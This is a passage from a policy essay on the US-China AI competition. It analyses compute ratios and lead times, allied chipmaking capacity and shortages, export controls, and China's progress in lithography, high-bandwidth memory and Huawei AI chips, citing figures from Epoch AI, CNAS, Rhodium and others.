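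The models behind Epoch AI's index provide better evidence. xAI used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train R1, released a month earlier. Grok 3 had nearly 90 times the training compute but scored slightly lower on the index, at 138.7 to R1's 139.3. The comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because R1 had the new reasoning training and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size.

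Talent, data and energy could also offset a shortage of chips, though more slowly. According to the Stanford index, the movement of AI researchers to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, so America is less able to count on recruiting people who might otherwise strengthen Chinese labs. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese approach to data that depends on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration". If it works, Chinese developers will learn a great deal from factories and other workplaces that American labs rarely see. Electricity is China's clearest advantage. It lets Chinese companies make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, provided they can get enough.

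### Why a sixfold advantage buys only months

Much of the puzzle disappears once both quantities are on the same scale. Call a lab's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, and the follower has the same methods but only 1/*R* of the chips. The follower then stands where the leader stood *L* years ago, where G^L = R. Taking logarithms,

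L = ln R / ln G

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Amodei roughly estimated that methods also improved fourfold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a *G* of about 16. If methods improve only twofold a year, *G* is about 8.

| Compute ratio (R) | Lead if G = 8 | Lead if G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 8 months |
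| 11 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 64 | 24 months | 18 months |

A ratio of 6 therefore gives a lead of eight to ten months, close to what CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4. Compute can decide which side is ahead and still give it only a short lead, because the whole field moves so quickly. The ratio of 11 that Anthropic cites gives 10 to 14 months, which barely reaches the bottom of its target of 12 to 24. A two-year lead would require a ratio of 64 if *G* is 8, and 256 if it is 16.

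The formula is crude because it treats each country as one lab and assumes new ideas reach the follower at once. If Chinese labs learned of each improvement six months late, the lead at *G* = 16 would be three months longer. Real leads are no longer than the formula predicts, which suggests ideas spread fast. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

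Kimi K3's gap of about five months is harder to explain. It corresponds to a ratio of only two or three, so unless the national ratio is as low as 3, which ChinaTalk's range allows, something must have made up for about half of China's shortage of chips. One possible explanation is distillation. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to a smaller model. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of this kind of copying, which Beijing denied. Another possible explanation is that Americans also use their compute for things other than developing models. Epoch AI notes that the top labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, and much of what they have goes to serving customers. If Chinese labs put a larger share of their chips into research,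 the ratio that matters for new models is smaller than the national one.

These explanations make different predictions. If chips and fast growth explain the gap, doubling the ratio should add three or four months to it. If serving customers explains it, the American lead should grow when OpenAI or Anthropic moves chips from customers to training, even if neither country gains any chips. Only the labs know how they divide their compute, so publishing that split would make it much easier to test these explanations.

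Results from two Chinese models count against distillation as the explanation for the gap. If distillation were the cause, Chinese models should be weakest where American ones refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for K3's poor cyber results. But GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber skills (about four months) than overall (six months). DeepSeek V4 did badly on PortBench, an ordinary programming task that American models have no reason to refuse. Training aimed at popular public tests would explain the PortBench result better.

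Washington's latest restrictions may settle part of the argument over how far chips explain the American lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, divide Chinese AI ability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from American chips and models. The second part is now under pressure from tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation, which could widen the gap through 2027, according to a CNBC report relayed by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months, which would be longer than the average since 2023 but well short of the 14-month maximum.

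If Chinese labs lost every rented chip, the ratio would rise from 6 to 10. By the formula, that would add two or three months to K3's five-month gap, making it seven or eight. A much wider gap by the end of 2027 would suggest that Chinese labs had been getting more from American models than from American chips.

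## What the United States and its allies can build

The compute ratio depends first on how many chips the allied countries can make, and premise 3 is that they will keep making far more than China. Their firms control nearly every difficult step of chipmaking. But in 2026 they couldn't make enough chips for their American customers, and most of the factories are outside the United States.

### Who holds each link

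The most detailed recent survey of allied strength is Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from August 2026. Rhodium, a research firm, groups the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel into one bloc. The percentages in the table below are Rhodium's. The time needed to build a chip factory comes from CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), and the other times are rough industry norms.

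| Link | Main suppliers | Allied share | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon | most AI chips | 2 to 3 years for a new design |
| Lithography | ASML | 100% | 1 to 2 years from order to delivery |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | 72% to 98%, by type of tool | about a year |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | 91% | 2 to 4 years for a factory |
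| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 100% | 2 to 4 years for a factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | most AI chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | about 75% in the United States alone | 1 to 2 years |
| Electricity | local utilities and plant owners | varies by country | often several years |

This concentration protects the allied lead, because a newcomer has to match firms with decades of experience. It also leaves the allies without a second supplier. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, build the capacity and reach high volume. For A14, the process due in 2028, he estimated five to seven years and said there were "no shortcuts". This long timeline prevents competitors from catching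 TSMC quickly, but also prevents TSMC from responding quickly when demand jumps.

Even a single step in the chip supply chain can depend on several countries. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego. The American parts help Washington claim jurisdiction over a Dutch product. But if the Dutch government stopped cooperating, no American company could build the machines.

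### Why chips ran short in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the supply of electricity usually limited how fast AI companies could add compute. By early 2026, the limit was the supply of chips, according to CNAS. In the early years of the boom, AI companies could get more chips by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's production slots and for memory. But production of AI compute was growing more than threefold a year, and once AI used most of the world's DRAM and nearly all the capacity of some TSMC lines, making more chips required building more factories.

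Those factories did not exist because TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They had reason to be careful because customers had ordered the same chips twice during the pandemic to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders lost money. Repeated gluts had also cut the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and TSMC kept some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple.

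CNAS reports several signs of tight chip supply. TSMC was using about 70 per cent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and more than 100 per cent by the end of the year, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and had reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona factory before construction began. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. HBM made the memory shortage worse because a gigabyte of it uses three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper.

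Foundries risk being left with empty factories if they build too much, whereas most of the harm from a shortage falls on their customers. TSMC's operating margin was 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so the shortage was hardly hurting it. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources saw the company asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. TSMC left its investment budget unchanged on the same day that it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

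TSMC had already raised its capital spending budget in July, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It also broke with its usual practice by adding 3-nanometre capacity after that process had reached its planned size (TrendForce, 2026). But demand kept growing. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026). The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

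### What each chip sold to China costs

Nvidia can sell to China and still supply every American customer when factories have spare capacity, but in a shortage it has to choose. CNAS argues that every chip exported to China in 2026 was one fewer for American and allied companies. Its best example is from March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales to China. Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American customers had firm orders. The January rule on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that they are not diverting capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify that.

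"One fewer" is a slight exaggeration. TSMC makes the H200 and Vera Rubin on different processes. It can convert older lines to 3-nanometre production, but that takes time and the exchange is not one for one. HBM and packaging are easier to move from one chip to another.

The shortage also matters less for the compute ratio than for the American companies that go without chips. On ChinaTalk's middle estimate, the United States has about 17.2 million H100-equivalents and China 2.8 million, a ratio of 6. Selling China 1 million that would otherwise go to American buyers would cut the ratio to 4.3. If TSMC had spare capacity and the United States lost nothing, the same sale would still cut it to 4.5. Most of the damage comes from China's gain, so the case against sales is nearly as strong when chips are plentiful.

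Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. CNAS, like Feith, answers that Beijing is building its own industry anyway. CNAS does want exports to allies to continue, because most of those chips go into data centres that American companies build abroad and use themselves.

### Money and factories

CNAS put the 2026 investment plans of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI. By October the plans had grown, with Fortune reporting about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Those four plans total up to about $740 billion, more than ten times TSMC's budget. These companies can raise their spending within months, but much of the extra money goes into higher prices until chip factories can meet the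 demand.

The US government has put in much less. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion in grants for factories, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded more than $30 billion of it, including $6.6 billion to TSMC. TSMC's first Arizona factory began producing 4-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2024, four and a half years after the company announced the project. Intel has also started making its most advanced chips in Arizona, but has delayed its Ohio factory until at least 2030. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

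In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, about 40 times its CHIPS Act grant. Its second Arizona factory will start production in the second half of 2027 instead of 2028 because American customers pressed for more chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The company is also considering a site in Texas. An analyst quoted in Newtalk's *赴德州建第2園區？* (2026) ("A second campus in Texas?") attributes that interest to American tariffs and demand for local supply, and says that nearly 75 per cent of TSMC's customers are American. The CHIPS Act probably helped to get the first factory built, but customer demand and the threat of tariffs explain more of the later expansion.

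Making chips in America costs more, but TSMC can afford it. Its Arizona subsidiary's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million (a little over $1 million) in one quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). But TSMC expects its new overseas factories to lower its company-wide gross margin by only two to four percentage points over the next several years. That margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and a company with ordinary profits might not accept such a reduction.

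Most new HBM will come from South Korea. In late 2025 SK Hynix began installing equipment in a new factory at Cheongju that cost more than 20 trillion won (about $14 billion). It planned to open the first of four larger factories at Yongin in 2027. Samsung restarted work on a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek and planned to begin production there in 2028. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in 2027. These dates suggest that memory will limit allied AI production for at least another year or two.

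### The case for a coalition

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy under President Biden, made the best-known case for pooling this capacity in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Underestimating China* (2025). They argued that size decides long contests between great powers. Britain industrialised first but lost its lead once larger countries learned its methods, and China now has about twice America's manufacturing capacity. In their view, the United States can match China only through "allied scale". By their figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and several other partners have a combined economy of about $60 trillion, compared with China's $18 trillion, and about half of world manufacturing, compared with China's third. Campbell and Doshi want these countries to share markets, technology and military production, which is more than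 most alliances do.

Rhodium's index quantifies a similar claim. It divides digital technology into eight layers and scores each bloc on each layer from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). The score is usually four times the bloc's share of world supply, counted by where production takes place. For example, the allies make 51 per cent of older types of chips, so they score 2.0. Rhodium averages these scores within each layer, and for a few layers it adds measures of demand or technical ability.

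| Layer | United States | Other allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Network equipment | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States scores about the same as China in semiconductors, and the bloc's dominance there comes almost entirely from America's partners. Across all eight layers, the United States scores a total of 10.5, China 13.9 and the whole bloc 17.2. Rhodium doesn't publish these totals, and the layers are not equally important, but they show why it concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale. It also calls China the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly every layer by itself.

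The index has two weaknesses that matter for AI chips. Its semiconductor score covers tools, materials and factories but leaves out design, so it ignores Nvidia's work and makes America look weaker than it is. The index also averages supply-chain links that cannot replace one another. It gives lithography no more weight than wafer cleaning, although better cleaning machines can't make up for a lack of lithography. China's weakest link therefore limits its chip production more than its average score suggests, and the allies' weakness in rare earths limits them in the same way.

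The size of the coalition also depends on its purpose. To stay ahead in AI compute, the United States mainly needs Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. It needs a coalition closer to Campbell and Doshi's only if it also wants to compete in phones, robots and network equipment. A small coalition is easier to hold together, but each member has more power over the others.

### What the allies want

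Allied governments share many of the US government's concerns about China, but their companies pay much of the cost of export controls. China bought more than a third of ASML's machines by value in 2024, and Tokyo Electron earned about two-fifths of its revenue there. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory chip factories in China and need American permission to keep supplying them with equipment.

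Foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen only modestly so far. According to Rhodium Group, the five largest saw their sales there shrink by about 3 per cent a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, following a boom. The five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36 per cent a year over the same period. Foreign firms still had about three-quarters of the Chinese market. If the whole market followed those two growth rates, Chinese suppliers would match foreign firms' sales there in a little over three years. Foreign toolmakers can read this as a reason to sell while they can, or as proof that China will replace them whatever they do.

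The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to go further and stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without repairs and spare parts, the machines would gradually fail, so the bill could hurt Chinese production more than a ban on new sales. It would also cost ASML and Tokyo Electron steady income and expose them to Chinese retaliation. Dutch and Japanese ministers would have to defend those losses to voters who had no say in the American law.

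American pressure has caused resentment even where it worked. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reported that some close allies were already calling for computing power from non-American suppliers. In September 2025 American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans who were helping to build a battery factory in Georgia, one of the investments Washington had been asking for. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users, days after launching it, when a newly discovered way round its safeguards raised export control issues. Rhodium reports that the episode strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", AI that a foreign government can't switch off.

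Rhodium expects such projects to be wasteful if each country builds its own, because small national data centres and factories cost more and divide the market. It prefers common rules and a protected market large enough to pay for research without Chinese customers. The market for AI chips is already large enough, since American demand alone exceeds what TSMC can make. The older chips used in cars and machines are a more serious problem. China made 40 per cent of them in 2025, and its prices could drive allied producers out. If AI spending fell, advanced chips would face the same problem, because TSMC and the memory makers would be left with factories they had built for the boom.

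Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that Washington launched with several allies in December 2025, is meant to reduce such waste. CNAS recommends using it to plan investment jointly, so that governments don't all subsidise the same bottleneck and neglect less visible inputs. The allies have a strong interest in joint planning, but the United States has also used tariffs to pull factories away from them, which makes the partnership harder to trust.

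### Power, permits and minerals

More chips help only if there is electricity to run them. Rhodium expects delays in grid connections, equipment orders and permits to keep the United States from adding much more supply by 2030 than it has already planned. China will have over twice as much power available for data centres, though its less efficient chips would use up most of that advantage. Microsoft called energy its main problem in late 2025, but OpenAI said a few months later that it was short of chips. If TSMC and the memory makers catch up with demand, power may become the limit again.

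Building abroad can relieve some of this pressure. CNAS has suggested using sites in Australia and Britain, and in May 2025 the Trump administration backed plans for a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. Japanese and South Korean companies can also supply more grid equipment and generators. But a data centre in the Gulf depends on a government that is not a treaty ally and has its own ambitions, so it adds to American compute only as long as the arrangement lasts.

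Minerals are the allies' weakest layer in the index, at 0.3 against China's 3.0. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials. New rare earth mines elsewhere take about eight years on average to develop, so the allies will depend on China into the 2030s. AI relies on these minerals through less obvious parts such as optical fibre, which needs germanium. China makes about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, and one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack.

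China can therefore answer a cut in machine supplies with a cut in materials. The allies have an easier short-term defence than China, because they need germanium only in tiny amounts. Governments and companies can store enough to last through a long interruption, whereas China can't stockpile EUV machines that nobody will sell it. Stockpiles would delay shortages but wouldn't end the allies' dependence on China. Even in Rhodium's optimistic scenario for 2035, the allies reach only 1.3 on minerals, while China still has 2.5.

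### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly within 180 kilometres of the Chinese coast. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them. Rhodium Group judges that the risk of serious Chinese pressure short of war is higher than usual during Trump's presidency.

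The new factories abroad will reduce this dependence slowly. As of October 2026, TSMC planned to build 13 more advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere. In 2025 it said about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. Taiwan has a reason to keep the rest at home, since many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them. When the US commerce secretary proposed in 2025 that half of America's chips come from American factories, Taiwan's vice premier publicly refused.

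Losing Taiwan would cut the supply of chips, but it could at first lengthen the American lead. If new AI chips stopped reaching both countries while methods kept improving fourfold a year, a China with one-sixth of American compute would need ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months, to reach the level the United States has today. With normal chip growth, it would need about eight months. American data centres would keep running, and Chinese labs would also lose new imports and new rented capacity. But Chinese foundries would still be producing chips, so the American compute advantage would shrink each month, and the allies could do little to rebuild for years. Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend if a crisis over Taiwan is short.

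### A weak manufacturer at the centre

In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) object that the United States has lost the industrial base a technology leader needs. They argue that when American companies moved chip production to Asia, they broke the link between designing a product and learning from making it. China has kept design and production together and employs about 105 million people in manufacturing, compared with 13 million in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald think China could build AI infrastructure at a speed that Western countries would struggle to match even if they worked together. They concede that semiconductors remain China's main constraint, but say the gap is narrowing.

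Japan's success in memory chips in the 1980s supports the argument that companies learn from production. The number of workers is weaker evidence, because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking with fewer than 100,000 employees. Designers and factories can also learn from each other when they are an ocean apart. TSMC's engineers plan new processes with Nvidia and other customers years in advance, and together they have produced better AI chips than any Chinese company that designs and makes its chips in-house. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany are all strong manufacturers, so the allies as a group don't share America's weakness in manufacturing.

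This reply defends premise 3 only by making it depend on the partners. New factories in the United States don't remove that dependence, because TSMC still holds the know-how. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company was discussing cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas. 郑 wrote that Wei was open to several kinds of arrangement but insisted that TSMC run the factory.

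## What Chinese state-backed development can build

China has no equivalent of TSMC, and ASML is not allowed to sell it the machines that TSMC's best factories depend on. Beijing has spent more than a decade trying to make up for both. This has so far produced a large, profitable industry in older chips and a small one in AI chips. The best estimates for 2026 put the total computing power of the chips produced by Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

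### How the state steers the industry

In 2014 the central government set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy shares in chip companies. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies put in about 139 billion yuan in the first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese suppliers to meet 40 per cent of the country's industrial demand for core components and materials by 2020, and 70 per cent by 2025. China fell well short of that goal in chips.

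The three rounds add up to roughly $100 billion over more than a decade, while TSMC alone planned to invest over $60 billion in 2026. But the Big Fund is only part of the state's support. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, according to *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025). The city of Hefei runs twelve venture capital funds for new technologies. In 2017 it agreed to pay four-fifths of the first 18 billion yuan for a memory chip project that became CXMT, now China's largest maker of DRAM. Even Moutai, a liquor company that Guizhou province controls, has set up funds that invest in chips and biotechnology. But cities raised much of this money by selling land, and the property slump has cut that income, which Williams calls a serious threat to the model.

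The state also supplies customers. In late 2025, according to press reports, officials told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production lines had to be Chinese. Some provinces halved electricity bills for data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Requiring chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment can help a toolmaker more than a subsidy, because a chipmaking machine improves mainly when a working factory uses it and reports its faults. Without pressure, factories avoided the risk of using Chinese machines. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a Chinese lithography machine.

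The money and the orders have produced companies with substantial revenue. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, had its first $3 billion quarter in mid-2026, with its factories 93.7 per cent full (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). The next quarter, its revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from Chinese customers (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). Most of that revenue comes from older kinds of chip. Hsiao concludes that Chinese foundries can now fill their factories, raise prices and make money on such chips, but have not closed the gap in lithography, precision measurement or the most advanced processes (*China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, 2026).

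### Printing small features without EUV

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one pass follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a factor that good engineering can reduce to about 0.28 but never below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and immersion, a film of water under the lens, which gives an NA of 1.35. They can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33, can print one of about 12 nanometres.

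Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels that don't match the size of anything on the chip. The finest metal lines in a 7-nanometre chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, so a foundry with only DUV machines has to build that layer from at least two interleaved patterns. A 5-nanometre chip has a half-pitch of about 14 nanometres, which takes three or four patterns. The patterns have to line up almost perfectly. If a process needed 30 extra passes and each one spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, the foundry would lose 26 per cent of its output.

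SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that SMIC was still increasing transistor density but that its chips used power much less efficiently than foreign ones (Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026)). Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, and TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density.

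Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of chips of area *A* without any is about e^(−*DA*). In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut each piece to about 400 square millimetres. At that same defect density, this would raise the share of working pieces from 18 to 35 per cent, though each chip would have less arithmetic power.

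Even then, manufacturing capacity falls short of demand. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity holds back Chinese AI chips more immediately than any weakness in design.

### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines that ASML delivered before the restrictions took effect (CSIS, *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*). To expand without ASML, it needs Chinese machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines, a first for China. The company makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and replacing them at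 five a year would take 36 years. Output will surely grow, but the best Chinese model is comparable to one that ASML designed in 2008, and making it good enough for chips below 10 nanometres would take a redesign and several more years (Tom's Hardware, *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*).

The EUV effort is more secretive. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and uses parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The main problem is the mirrors, because nobody in China can match those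 that Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and promised commercial production in three to five years. It claimed that 90 per cent of the parts were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines in volume, because a dimmer light takes longer to expose each wafer. Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected that the announcement was mainly meant to attract funds and persuade Washington that its restrictions were futile. One recalled that China had earlier announced a DUV machine and said he had yet to hear of it in mass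 production.

Volume production can also come many years after a prototype. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold their first chips made with EUV in 2019. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* places the Shenzhen prototype roughly level with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 or 12 years before TSMC's first large-scale 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for comparable Chinese production. A second method adds the 23 years the whole industry needed to the start date of China's own effort, which gives 2038 to 2044. For Chinese DUV machines able to make 7-nanometre chips in volume, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

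These forecasts rest on a single company's experience, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and which approaches failed, it can hire or hack people who built the machines, and its suppliers don't have to make a profit. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. But a programme twice as fast as ASML's would still not produce 5-nanometre chips at scale until 2031 or 2032. Chinese suppliers are also weak in simpler products, providing less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines require.

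### Memory

For the next two or three years, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will hold China back more than lithography. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT has only begun to make HBM, and its product is two generations behind the best.

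Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic, and then writes the answer token by token, which needs fast memory. The first version of the Ascend 950 is for the reading stage and appears to use ordinary, slower memory. A second version, due at the end of 2026, is for the writing stage and uses HBM.

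Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It expects half to use slower memory, about 510,000 to use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 to use HBM from Chinese factories. But SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

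### Software and very large systems

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion. The B300's memory is only twice as fast, and if the Huawei chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two are level on memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters for running models, so Huawei is closer to Nvidia in that use than the gap in operations per second suggests.

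Huawei makes up part of its remaining gap with Nvidia by wiring many chips together. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that every chip can send data to any other at full speed. It takes 486 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to match the arithmetic speed of 72 Nvidia B300s. Huawei's current system links 384 older chips, and one due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192, too many to give every pair a fast connection. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but distant chips share links that can clog, so performance depends on whether the software can keep frequent exchanges between nearby chips. Models built from many small specialist parts suit this arrangement fairly well, since they exchange many tiny messages. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the arrangement works in practice. Using more parts also leads to more failures and a larger power bill.

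Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't finish a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier, though. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, and each such attempt exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, and will face higher costs where they can't.

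Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, which would give its chips the density of a much more advanced process without EUV. Most of the tools for this are free of export controls, and Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both layers have to work and a larger layer is more likely to have a defect. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of stacks of the largest AI chips would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

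### How much computing power Huawei can produce

The estimate that opponents of chip sales cite most often comes from the Council on Foreign Relations. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce computing power equal to 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic used those figures in its scenarios for 2028. They are McGuire's high case, which assumes Huawei can make twice as many chips as in his middle estimate.

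| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 2026 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4%, at most 6% |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
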